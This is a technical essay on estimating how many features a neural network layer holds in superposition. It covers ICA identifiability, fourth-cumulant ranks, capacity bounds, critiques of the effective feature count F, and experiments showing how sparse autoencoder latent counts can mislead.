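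Podosinnikova and colleagues get their extra matrices by reweighting the inputs. They choose a vector t, give each input a weight proportional to exp(t · h), and compute the covariance again. Inputs whose activations point along t now count for more. For independent features the result is

C_t = Σ ω_i(t) w_i w_i^T,

where ω_i(t) is the variance of feature i after the reweighting. Changing t changes these variances but not the matrices w_i w_i^T. With enough different choices of t, the number of linearly independent matrices among the C_t should therefore equal the number of features, as long as the w_i w_i^T are themselves linearly independent. This can happen for up to m(m + 1)/2 features, the same ceiling as for the flattened fourth cumulant.

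The pentagon gives 3 independent matrices, again the maximum for two neurons, and the two orthogonal features give 2. The Gaussian cloud gives 1, because this kind of reweighting shifts a Gaussian's mean and leaves its covariance unchanged.

Their algorithm then searches the space spanned by these matrices for rank-1 matrices, since each w_i w_i^T has rank 1. Based on experiments, they conjecture that it can find a feature direction for up to about m²/4 features, or 147,456 in a layer of 768. They prove this for random directions when there are fewer than about 2m log m features. They prefer reweighted covariances to fourth cumulants because the covariances need fewer samples. However, the algorithm takes the number of features as an input. To find that number, someone would have to judge which directions in a 295,296-dimensional space were signal and which were sampling noise.

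### When do the activations determine the features?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of models in which h = Wf and the entries of f are independent. An ICA model is identifiable if the distribution of h determines W, apart from the order and scale of its columns. These two ambiguities are unavoidable because renumbering the features and doubling f_i while halving w_i both leave h unchanged.

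*Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) presents a theorem that Eriksson and Visa Koivunen published the same year. If the features are independent, none of them is Gaussian, and no two directions lie along the same line, then the model is identifiable and the distribution of h also determines the number of features. The theorem sets no upper limit on that number, so in principle one could identify five thousand features from two neurons.

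Gaussian features are the exception. If two independent Gaussian features have the same variance, any rotation of the pair is another pair of independent Gaussian features with that variance, so the data are equally consistent with either pair of directions.

Wang and Seigal settled the borderline case, in which exactly one feature is Gaussian. The distribution may not determine that feature's direction. For example, suppose that, of the three directions used earlier, the features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are non-Gaussian and the one along (1, 1) is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal construct another model with exactly the same distribution in which the Gaussian feature points along (1, 2). The two non-Gaussian features keep their directions, but one gains some Gaussian noise and the other loses some to compensate.

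This is possible because the Gaussian appears only in the covariance, and adding or removing Gaussian noise along w_i changes the covariance by a multiple of w_i w_i^T. A false direction b can therefore replace the true one whenever bb^T is a combination of the matrices w_i w_i^T. Wang and Seigal prove that the model is identifiable exactly when the true directions are the only choices of b that meet this condition, again assuming that no two true directions lie on one line.

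For generic directions this gives a numerical limit. Symmetric m by m matrices form a space of m(m + 1)/2 dimensions, and the matrices bb^T form a curved surface of m dimensions inside it. The span of the d matrices w_i w_i^T generally avoids the rest of that surface as long as d + m is at most m(m + 1)/2, or

d ≤ m(m − 1)/2.

For 768 neurons, the limit is 294,528, including the Gaussian. With one more feature the model is no longer identifiable. (For some other widths, the result at one more depends on the particular directions.)

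Above this limit, only the direction of the Gaussian is ambiguous, so the limit is not the largest number of features detectable in a layer of 768 neurons. Wang and Seigal also cite an older theorem that the directions of the non-Gaussian features remain unique even with several Gaussians. This helps with real measurements, because independent Gaussian noise in every neuron amounts to m extra Gaussian sources. The noise changes the covariance but contributes nothing to the fourth cumulant.

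Even when the feature directions are known, whether a decoder can identify the features active on a given input depends on sparsity and on the type of decoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders for a million possible features with 100 active at once. If the directions are known and suitably random, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, ignoring constant factors.

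An intermediate goal is to recover the distribution of each feature. Eriksson gives conditions under which the activations determine this too, up to shifts and changes of scale. With ten neurons, these conditions can hold for as many as 220 non-Gaussian features with finite variances, provided that each feature's characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its distribution) is never zero. On-off features meet this last condition unless they are active exactly half the time. In favourable cases, then, the activations determine how often each feature is active as well as its direction.

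### Opposite pairs and regular shapes

The requirement that no two directions lie on the same line rules out the simplest form of superposition. If w_2 = −w_1, the two features contribute (f_1 − f_2)w_1 to the activations, which is indistinguishable from a single feature with the value f_1 − f_2. Eriksson points out that features whose directions lie on the same line always merge like this. Some distributions can also be written as sums of any number of independent parts, so a single feature with such a distribution could equally well be ten features along the same line.

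Toy models often represent two features in opposite directions. In Elhage and colleagues' networks with 60 features in 30 dimensions, ICA would find 30 sources, the same number that participation ratio gives. When rock, paper and scissors form a triangle and heads and tails form an opposite pair, the flattened fourth cumulant has rank 4. Each corner of the triangle adds one to the rank, but heads and tails together add only one.

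An assumption beyond independence can separate the merged features. If features are never negative, a single feature can push activations in only one direction along a line, so there must be at least two features if activations fall on both sides of zero.

The regular pentagon satisfies Eriksson and Koivunen's conditions, so the full distribution determines its five directions. But its fourth cumulant, like its covariance, is the same in every direction, so it contains no information about the pentagon's orientation.

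Suppose three on-off features point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each is active 7.2 percent of the time with a value of 1.09. They have the same covariance and fourth cumulant as the pentagon above, so those two statistics can't tell the shapes apart. The third cumulant can, because it varies with direction for the triangle and is zero in every direction for the pentagon. The pentagon's orientation first appears in the fifth cumulant, which is proportional to cos 5θ, where θ is the angle from one of the corners. If the features were positive and negative equally often, all the odd cumulants would be zero, and the orientation would first appear in the tenth.

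This is partly because there are only two neurons, so a fourth-order tensor has just five distinct entries. In wider layers the tensor has many more distinct entries, so it can distinguish more directions.

### How quickly the signal fades

A sum of independent variables looks more Gaussian as the number of variables grows, and a projection of h is a sum of many features. The information in higher cumulants therefore gets harder to measure as more features are active together.

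Suppose d on-off features have unit-length directions that approximately form a tight frame, and each is active with a small probability p. The variance along any unit vector u is about pd/m. A sparse on-off feature has a fourth cumulant of about p, and (u · w_i)⁴ averages 3/(m(m + 2)) over all possible directions u. So the typical excess kurtosis is

p · d · 3/(m(m + 2)) ÷ (pd/m)² ≈ 3/(pd).

The excess kurtosis depends on the total number of features only through pd, the average number of active features. A thousand features active 1 percent of the time and a million active 0.001 percent of the time both give an excess kurtosis of about 0.3.

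When 768 neurons represent 16,384 features, each active with probability p = 0.001, about 16 features are active at once and a typical projection has an excess kurtosis of 0.18. With T inputs, the standard error for a nearly Gaussian projection is about √(24/T), or 0.005 for a million inputs, so 0.18 is easy to detect. At p = 0.1, about 1,600 features are active and the excess kurtosis falls to about 0.0009 (calculated with the exact fourth cumulant, because p is no longer small), which is far too small to detect in one projection with a million inputs.

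Methods that look for individual features rely on the excess kurtosis being higher along a feature's own direction. There, the feature adds a full p to the fourth cumulant, which raises the excess kurtosis to about

(3 + m²/d)/(pd).

With 16,384 features and p = 0.001, m²/d is 36. The excess kurtosis is about 2.4 along a feature's own direction and 0.18 along a typical one, so features stand out. With a million features and the same number active at once, m²/d is only 0.6, and the two values are 0.22 and 0.18. The difference is then so small that finding features by their kurtosis can be impractical, even if they are identifiable in theory.

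### What if the features are not independent?

All the results from ICA assume independent features, but the features of real data depend on one another. For example, Prieto and colleagues' text experiments showed that words in a passage predict one another. This dependence adds terms to the fourth cumulant that involve several features at once, and the cumulant's rank is no longer simply related to the number of features.

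The rank of the flattened fourth cumulant can fail to match the number of features, as the idealised circle of months shows. The activations lie on a circle in two dimensions, and their fourth cumulant is nonzero and the same in every direction. Its flattening has rank 3, but the layer represents one angle, two coordinates or twelve months, depending on what one counts.

The error can be worse when there are no features at all. Suppose the activations are an isotropic Gaussian cloud whose size varies between inputs, with a standard deviation three times as large on one input in ten. The excess kurtosis is then about 5.3 in every direction, and the flattened fourth cumulant has full rank. In a layer of 768 neurons, someone who assumed independent features would conclude that there were at least 295,296 of them. This is a realistic concern for language models, because massive activations make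 some activation vectors far longer than others. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length would remove this effect, but not other kinds of dependence.

Sparsity is another way to choose among the codes that fit. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that without an extra principle, any invertible d by d matrix M turns one explanation into another, since Wf = (WM)(M⁻¹f). Overcomplete ICA (ICA with more sources than neurons) chooses among these explanations by requiring independence, while sparse coding requires that only a few features be active on each input. Replacing f with M⁻¹f usually makes many features active at once, which rules out most of the alternatives. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that the directions are identifiable when the data are sparse enough and include enough different combinations of active features.

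In the pentagon layer, the inputs with exactly one active feature fall on five points, and explaining each input with a single non-negative feature requires five directions. The same rule finds two features in an opposite pair, where ICA finds one. The features need not be independent, as long as each is sometimes active without the features that usually accompany it.

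## How do dictionary-based counts rise above the width?

Dictionary methods can count more features than neurons because they decompose each activation vector separately, before averaging over inputs. A covariance matrix averages over inputs first, which discards which directions were active on which input. Dictionary methods also produce one entry per latent, and the researcher can choose any number of latents.

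### Rebuilding each activation from a few directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders are a recent form of sparse dictionary learning. Older methods usually search separately for the best list of coefficients z for each activation vector h, which is too slow for a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a trained encoder to predict z in a single step.

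The pentagon shows why such a method would learn five directions even though two span the plane. A dictionary of the five pentagon directions can reconstruct every activation with zero error. So can a dictionary of two perpendicular axes and their opposites, which needs four latents because latents can't be negative. Only the penalty on the total size of z can therefore separate the two dictionaries.

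Suppose all dictionary directions have length 1. A sum of vectors is never longer than their combined lengths, so rebuilding a vector of length 1 takes coefficients that add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if the vector lies along a dictionary direction. With the pentagon dictionary, every input with one active feature therefore has a penalty of 1. With the perpendicular axes, the average penalty is at least 1.26, however we rotate them. For these inputs, the smallest possible penalty requires all five directions.

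An SAE's encoder can find the right coefficients too. When one feature is active with value 1, the inner products of h with the five directions are 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. The encoder

z_i = ReLU((w_i · h − 0.309) / 0.691)

turns these into 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. It is exactly right on the 98 percent of inputs with at most one active feature. It does make mistakes: if two features 144 degrees apart are active together, it misses both and activates the latent between them. That happens on about 1 percent of inputs.

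### How many features can a layer hold?

The limit of m applies to perpendicular directions, so a count above m doesn't contradict it. But a layer can't hold unlimited features, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate with colours. In their example, red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. If each mixture can use at most two of the three colours, each point corresponds to only one mixture. The number of features that fit depends on how many are active at once.

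Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put numbers on this. They consider d features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active on any input. Each feature gets one fixed linear probe, which must read its value to within ε on every such input. They prove that a width of order k² log d is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. (The lower bound assumes, among other things, that k is small compared with d.)

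The proof that k² log d is enough uses random directions, whose coordinates are all ±1/√m:

1. If every two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features change any reading by less than ε in total.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, the probability that two given directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2).
3. There are fewer than d²/2 pairs. So if d² exp(−mμ²/2) is below 1 for μ = ε/k, some choice of directions has no bad pair. This holds when m is greater than 4k² ln(d)/ε².

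Solving the last formula for the number of features shows that m neurons can hold at least exp(mε²/4k²). With 768 neurons and ε = 0.5, that is about 7 × 10²⁰ features if only one is active at a time and about 160,000 if two are. With three active, the formula guarantees only about 200, fewer than the 768 that would fit if each feature had its own neuron. The true capacity is higher than this bound, but it falls quickly as more features become active together.

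The lower bound starts from the d × d matrix of every probe's response to every feature, which has rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some probe responds this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and activating those k features together makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

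Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe, as in an SAE's encoder, makes no real difference to the width needed to tell active features from inactive ones on every allowed input. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so it can't reverse the order of two readings. If the linear reading is higher for some input without the feature than for one with it, no threshold separates them. The ReLU's large gains in the earlier examples were in average squared error, which is a different standard.

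The k² comes from requiring interference to stay small for every combination of active features, including the worst. Overlaps between random directions are typically about 1/√m. In the worst case, k of them have the same sign and add up to k/√m. Usually they partly cancel, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the interference as about √(k/m). Keeping interference below ε therefore takes a width proportional to k² in the worst case, but only to k in the usual case.

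Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version of the second statement. For random directions, a given set of k active features and no noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) keeps all d readings within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million features and ε = 0.5, the two formulas give these sufficient widths:

| Features active at once | For every combination | For a given combination, with 99 percent probability |
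|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 50 | 553,000 | 7,650 |

A language model probably doesn't need to handle every combination of 50 features, so the last column seems more relevant. By that standard, a layer a few thousand neurons wide has room for a million features with a couple of dozen active at a time.

A nonlinear decoder can do better still. If the directions are known and suitable, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination exactly. Among all lists z that reproduce h, the decoder picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size. An SAE's training penalises the same total, but its encoder must find z in one step. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle decode iteratively, so a model could pack features more densely than a standard SAE can recover. A dictionary-based count could then be too low.

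None of these results shows how many features a layer actually contains. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions a language model has room for, and bases the tolerated overlap on the similarities between the model's token embeddings. The estimate is exponentially sensitive to that tolerance. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the random-directions argument above guarantees 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps below 0.2. A layer with room for that many directions could still contain far fewer features.

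### Dictionary size, active latents and effective features

People quote three different numbers as the feature count of an SAE. The largest is the dictionary size D, which the researcher chooses before training, so it is not a measurement.

The number of latents that ever activate is usually smaller than the dictionary's total. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million activated. This number also depends on the amount of text, since a latent that activates once in a billion words will look inactive in a sample of a million.

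The effective feature count F of Bereska and colleagues gives less weight to latents that do little. They add up each latent's activations over the whole sample and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share p_i. Then

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i) and ψ = F/m,

where ψ is their measure of superposition. This is the effective rank formula applied to a different list. The earlier proof carries over unchanged, so F is at most the number of nonzero shares and therefore at most D. The width m doesn't appear anywhere in it.

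Why use shares of activation, and not of variance or of error reduced? The paper argues that the SAE's penalty acts as a budget, so that each latent's activation reflects its contribution to the reconstruction. An appendix supports this with a formula in which the activation equals w_i · r_i divided by the penalty strength λ, where r_i is the part of h that the other latents leave unexplained. That formula isn't right. For a direction of length 1, setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

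z_i = w_i · r_i − λ/2.

An active latent's value is roughly the amount of its direction present in h, minus a constant. Removing the latent would raise the squared error by z_i² + λz_i, which grows roughly as z_i² when the activation is strong. Activation shares are a reasonable convention, but they don't follow from the loss.

In the pentagon layer, the covariance has an effective rank of 2. The five latents have equal shares by symmetry, even counting the inputs on which the encoder makes mistakes, so F is exactly 5 and ψ is 2.5. Giving the SAE 40 latents wouldn't change these values if the other 35 never activated.

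F moves much further from the number of features when some are far more common than others. Take one million on-off features in 768 neurons, where feature i is active with probability 0.1/i, and suppose an ideal SAE gives each its own latent. The shares are then 1/(14.39 i), and

ln F = ln 14.39 + (Σ (ln i)/i) / 14.39 = 2.67 + 6.63 = 9.29,

so F is about 10,900. With random directions, this layer has a participation ratio of about 121. (The similar layer with a participation ratio of 108 had features with values −1, 0 and 1. Since latents can't be negative, each of those features would need two of them, and F would double.)

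F is well above the width here but only about 1 percent of the number of features. ψ is 14, although the layer has 1,300 features per neuron. The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of list, since the participation ratio of the same million shares is 126, which is below the width.

If the shares fall as 1/i² instead, F drops to about 5. The layer still has a million features and an ideal SAE still has a latent for each, but ψ is now 0.007. Unlike effective rank, F can exceed the width, but a low F, like a low effective rank, doesn't rule out superposition.

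### How well does the effective count work in tests?

Bereska and colleagues' most direct test used 100 toy models, each compressing 20 features into 5 neurons. The probability that a feature was zero ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models, and the training loss weighted each successive feature 0.7 times as much as the one before. For each model, they collected 10,000 activation vectors and trained an SAE with 40 latents.

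They first calculated a reference value for each toy model's superposition directly from its weights, W, which are visible in a toy model. An entropy-based measure and a simpler one, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, both correlated at 0.99 with the interference patterns in the weights. They then calculated F from the SAE's activations alone, as one would have to in a real network, and it correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. The simpler measure failed when they applied it to the SAE's weights, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where it should have given 1 to 4.

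This is good evidence that F can rank networks by how much superposition they have, including networks with more features than neurons. It's weaker evidence that F gives the right number, because the correlation would still be 0.94 if every estimate were doubled. The reference values were also summaries of the weights, not counts of the features a decoder could recover to a stated accuracy.

A second experiment used Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights. One program reversed sequences of up to five digits and the other sorted them. The researchers compressed both the compiled models and transformers they had trained from scratch on the same tasks into fewer and fewer dimensions. F settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model began with 45 dimensions, so its ψ started at about 0.3 and rose towards 1 as the width shrank,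 but never exceeded 1. When the width fell below 12, F fell with it and performance eventually collapsed.

The SAEs in this experiment had 100 latents, so the formula allowed F to exceed the layer width. The paper attributes the lack of superposition to the tasks using most of their features on most inputs, since without sparsity, superposition would cause too much interference. This fits the theory, and the collapse in performance at about the same point is encouraging. But the researchers had originally hoped to create different levels of superposition and check F against them. Because no superposition appeared, the experiment only tests whether F stays low in its absence.

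F also gave sensible results in a test that separates superposition from polysemantic neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons more polysemantic because the network has to spread each feature over several neurons to preserve it. In small networks trained to compute parities, dropout cut F by up to half. The proposed explanation is that the redundant copies leave room for fewer features. In a network learning modular addition, F dropped sharply when the network went from memorising examples to solving new ones.

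The paper's language-model test used Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512, with existing SAEs of 32,768 latents per layer and 20,000 text samples. In the MLP of layer 1 (the block of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately), about 21,000 latents activated at least once. F was 5,600, or about 11 effective features per neuron.

However, a figure caption in the same paper gives 10,000 features for that MLP, about 20 times the number of neurons, and the text also mentions a factor of 20 elsewhere. The paper doesn't reconcile the two values. Both are far above 512, so the count exceeds the width either way, but the size of the effect is uncertain by almost a factor of two. The paper also reports that F levels off after 20,000 samples. That is the size of the whole sample described in its appendix, so it's hard to judge whether F would stay level with more samples.

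### Is F the number of neurons needed to avoid interference?

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, a much stronger interpretation than "a weighted count of latents". On this view, a layer with ψ = 1 is at the limit of lossless storage, and one with ψ = 2 has compressed its features twofold and lost something. They base this interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem, which they take to show that a distribution with entropy H fits losslessly into e^H equal channels.

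The theorem instead concerns a source that emits one symbol at a time, each drawn independently from the same distribution. A long message from this source takes about H/ln 2 bits per symbol, and no lossless code can do better. With eight equally likely symbols, F is 8, but the theorem gives 3 bits, which three on-off neurons could carry. Using eight neurons, one per symbol, would be a very uncompressed code.

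The larger problem is that a layer's features don't arrive one at a time. Several are active on each input, and the width they need depends on how many. The shares p_i can't reflect this, because they pool the activations from all inputs. Consider two sets of 1,000 on-off features:

- In the first set, exactly one feature is active on each input, and all are equally common.
- In the second set, each feature is active on half of the inputs, independently of the others.

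Every feature has a share of 1/1,000 in both sets, so F is 1,000 for both.

The first set fits into two neurons. If we space the 1,000 directions evenly around a circle and let c be the cosine of the angle between neighbours, then ReLU((w_i · h − c)/(1 − c)) is exactly 1 when feature i is active and 0 when any other feature is active. This code would need extremely precise activations, because c is 0.99998. But even if we require every overlap to be below 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for noise, 111 neurons are enough by the formula from the random-directions proof.

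The second set needs 1,000 neurons if each feature is to have a linear probe with a threshold. Suppose probe b_i separates the inputs with feature i from those without it. Any combination of the other features can occur on either side, so the probe's response to its own feature has to outweigh all its other responses put together:

b_i · w_i > Σ_{j≠i} |b_i · w_j|.

If every diagonal entry of a matrix exceeds the total size of the other entries in its row, the matrix is invertible. The 1,000 by 1,000 table of probe responses therefore has rank 1,000, and its rank can't exceed the number of neurons.

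So F is the same for a set of features that needs two neurons and a set that needs a thousand. If the pentagon's five features were never active together, the encoder given earlier would read them all perfectly from two neurons, even though ψ would be 2.5.

Perhaps "without interference" should mean that all the feature directions are perpendicular, regardless of what a decoder could achieve. The number of neurons needed is then the number of features. One million features would need a million neurons, not the 10,900 that F gives when their shares fall as 1/i. Giving a neuron to each of the 10,900 most common features and dropping the rest would lose 31 percent of the total activation. The paper gives the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features that needs only 50 effective ones because most activate rarely. With perpendicular directions, that network would still need 1,000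 neurons, because even a rarely active feature needs its own direction.

To calculate the information per input, we would have to include the number of features active together. Shi and colleagues explain that specifying which k of d features are active takes on the order of k log₂(d/k) bits, plus the bits needed to give their values to the required precision. Specifying which 16 of 16,384 features are active therefore takes about 160 bits. By contrast, if the features are equally common, F is 16,384 whether 16 or 1,600 of them are active at once.

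F can still be read correctly as a measure of how widely the SAE's activity spreads over its dictionary. If one unit of activation is drawn at random from the SAE's total over the sample, F is the number of equally used latents that would make its source equally hard to guess. The paper's limitations section is close to this reading. It describes F as the effective size of an alphabet and recommends using it to compare networks, not to count features in absolute terms. That advice fits the evidence from the toy models better than the claim about lossless storage does.

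In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) connect SAEs to information theory in a way closer to coding. They treat the latents as a message that explains the activations, and look for explanations that are both accurate and short. The formula for F does not include accuracy, so two SAEs with the same shares get the same F even if one reconstructs the activations badly.

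## Does a count above the width prove that the network holds that many features?

A count above the width does not prove that the network holds that many features, because the researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has. The count is informative only if the latents correspond to the layer's features, and experiments have found several ways they don't.

### One feature, many latents

Take the idealised layer that represents the time of year as a point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. It uses two dimensions to carry one angle. Suppose an SAE has D latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle. The exact reconstruction with the least total activation uses the two latents on either side of the point. Averaged over the year, their values add up to tan(π/D) / (π/D):

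| Latents (D) | Average total activation | Effective feature count (F) | F per neuron (ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.023 | 12 | 6 |
| 52 | 1.001 | 52 | 26 |
| 365 | 1.00002 | 365 | 182.5 |

The sparsity penalty is proportional to the second column, so enlarging the dictionary always lowers the loss a little. F just returns the size of the dictionary, even though a researcher would probably label the 12 latents as months and the 52 as weeks, and the labels would fit.

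Something similar happens in language models. Shi and colleagues tested five SAE architectures on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the latents tiled curved representations of things like years and temperatures. Explained variance kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents per curve, and it levelled off only when the number of latents far exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Most dictionaries split the years in two ways at once, with some latents for decades and others for final digits.

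Extra latents can lower the loss even when the data isn't curved. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, the data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were only two things to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty strength up to about 7. The extra latents presumably helped rebuild the scatter around the two centres. When a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, researchers call it feature splitting. In GPT-2 small, at least ten latents shared a single yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence, and most of them fired on separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

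### Latents that combine features

An SAE can also learn a latent for "red triangle" when the underlying features are "red" and "triangle". The forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests the smallest case, with two colours and two shapes. Every input has one colour and one shape. The toy model stores the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. In nearly every run, the SAE's latents pointed along the diagonals, one for each combination of colour and shape.

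The penalty explains part of this. If a colour and a shape both have value 1, separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single diagonal latent has an activation of √2. If the two values vary independently between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 for separate latents and 0.94 for diagonal ones, so diagonal latents still have a small advantage.

But the penalty can't be the whole explanation. The post also reports tests on inputs in which a colour or a shape appeared alone 75 percent of the time. The penalty then averages 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for diagonal ones, which favours separate latents, yet some SAEs still learned combinations. The combinations were also cleaner when the values were independent, even though their advantage is smaller in that case. The post calls this result strange.

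With two colours and two shapes, there are four features and four combinations, so the count is correct only by coincidence. With five colours and three shapes, there are eight features and 15 combinations. The post predicts that SAEs will recover the true features when the sets are large, because each combination is then rare, but it didn't test this.

Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which a second SAE was trained on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. With 2,304 latents, about four active per direction, the second SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions. This suggests that many of the first SAE's latents are mixtures of a smaller set of parts. However, the experiment used only the directions, so it can't show whether GPT-2 uses the parts or the mixtures.

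Absorption is a related error that affects features in a hierarchy. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions w_1 and w_2. If each has its own latent, the word "short" has a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along w_1 + w_2 can reconstruct the same activations with a value of √2, so the loss is lower if the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short". An SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B had a latent that detected words beginning with S fairly well but missed "short". A latent for that word carried the information about its first letter instead. Absorption changes what the latents represent, though not necessarily how many there are.

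Errors can go the other way too. A dictionary with too few latents tends to merge correlated features, which makes the count too low.

### Do other training runs find the same latents?

If latents were the network's own features, SAEs trained from different random seeds should learn the same ones. Shi and colleagues report mixed results. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, 94 percent of the first dictionary's latents had a counterpart in the second with a cosine of at least 0.7. Another study found that the latents that reappeared carried most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text but still fell within subspaces that did reappear. One explanation is that each run picks different axes for the same information. If so, counting the axes overstates how much information there is.

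Agreement between runs is weaker evidence when a feature is curved, because latents that divide the curve differently can still match closely. Suppose two runs each learn 12 latents spaced evenly around the time-of-year circle. If one set is rotated 15 degrees from the other, one run's "months" begin halfway through the other's, but every latent still has a counterpart with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

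### Fifty variables and a thousand animals

A hypothetical network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw the animal those numbers describe. All fifty numbers matter for every drawing, so they are not sparse. An SAE trained on them might find a latent for "giraffe" and another for "elephant", and a larger SAE might add "fat giraffe". With a thousand animals in the data, the count of latents could reach a thousand, although the later layers use only fifty variables and have no separate representation of a giraffe.

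The definition of superposition doesn't rule this reading out. Let feature i be 1 when the request is for animal i and 0 otherwise. The activations are then a sum of feature values times directions, the thousand directions overlap, and a decoder that picks the nearest animal recovers every feature perfectly. The thousand animals are therefore in superposition by Prieto and colleagues' definition. That definition takes the list of features as given, so it can't determine whether the animals or the fifty variables are the right list.

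Interventions could separate the two cases:

- Set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, which never appeared in the data. If the later layers work with the fifty variables, the network should draw one, even though no latent for unicorns exists.
- Add the "giraffe" and "elephant" directions together. If the later layers read animals as separate features, both should affect the drawing as animals. If they read the fifty variables, the result should be one strange animal with the summed measurements.

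Fifty variables stored along fixed directions produce at most fifty nonzero covariance eigenvalues, so an accurate rank well above fifty would show that the layer carries something else. A rank of fifty wouldn't show whether the layer carries anything beyond those variables.

The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that each latent is one of the model's variables, but a weak reason to doubt superposition in language models. A network that only draws animals does one thing on every input, whereas a language model has to handle Latin grammar, computer code and political opinion, and rarely all at once. A separate set of dense variables for each task could easily need more coordinates than the layer has neurons. The model could save space by letting tasks share dimensions, which is superposition between tasks even if the variables within each task are dense. An SAE trained on text from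 all these tasks also has less room to devote a thousand latents to animals.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions of the models with random weights. For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 latents and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar. When they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell to about chance.

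This doesn't necessarily mean that the SAEs invented features. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its widest layer in these tests has only 4,096 neurons. An untrained model assigns each token a random direction, and a decoder can identify the token from that direction. A count above the width would therefore be correct for token identities, although the network has learned nothing. In support of this reading, Heap and colleagues found that a latent's strongest activations in random networks were usually concentrated on one or a few tokens, whereas in trained networks they spread over more tokens in later layers.

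Random layers may also make data look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a small random network and found that SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser activations than they used for the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

Tests with known content separate trained from random networks much better. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that recovered the state of the board with a score of 0.85 when trained on a chess-playing model, but only 0.01 when trained on a random network with the same architecture. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the SAEs had found real information but not all of it.

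### SAEs with frozen directions

Another control keeps the trained language model and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 neurons. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, "soft-frozen", each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are results for one architecture:

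| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without side effects | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Descriptions of soft-frozen latents also predicted their activity almost as well as descriptions of fully trained ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

The count of live latents doesn't distinguish these SAEs. In the fully trained version, 0.1 percent of the latents were dead, compared with 0.5 percent in the version with frozen directions. Both therefore have about 32 live latents per neuron, which is the ratio the researchers chose. Excluding dead latents is sensible, but it doesn't rule out random directions, because a latent can easily stay alive while pointing in one.

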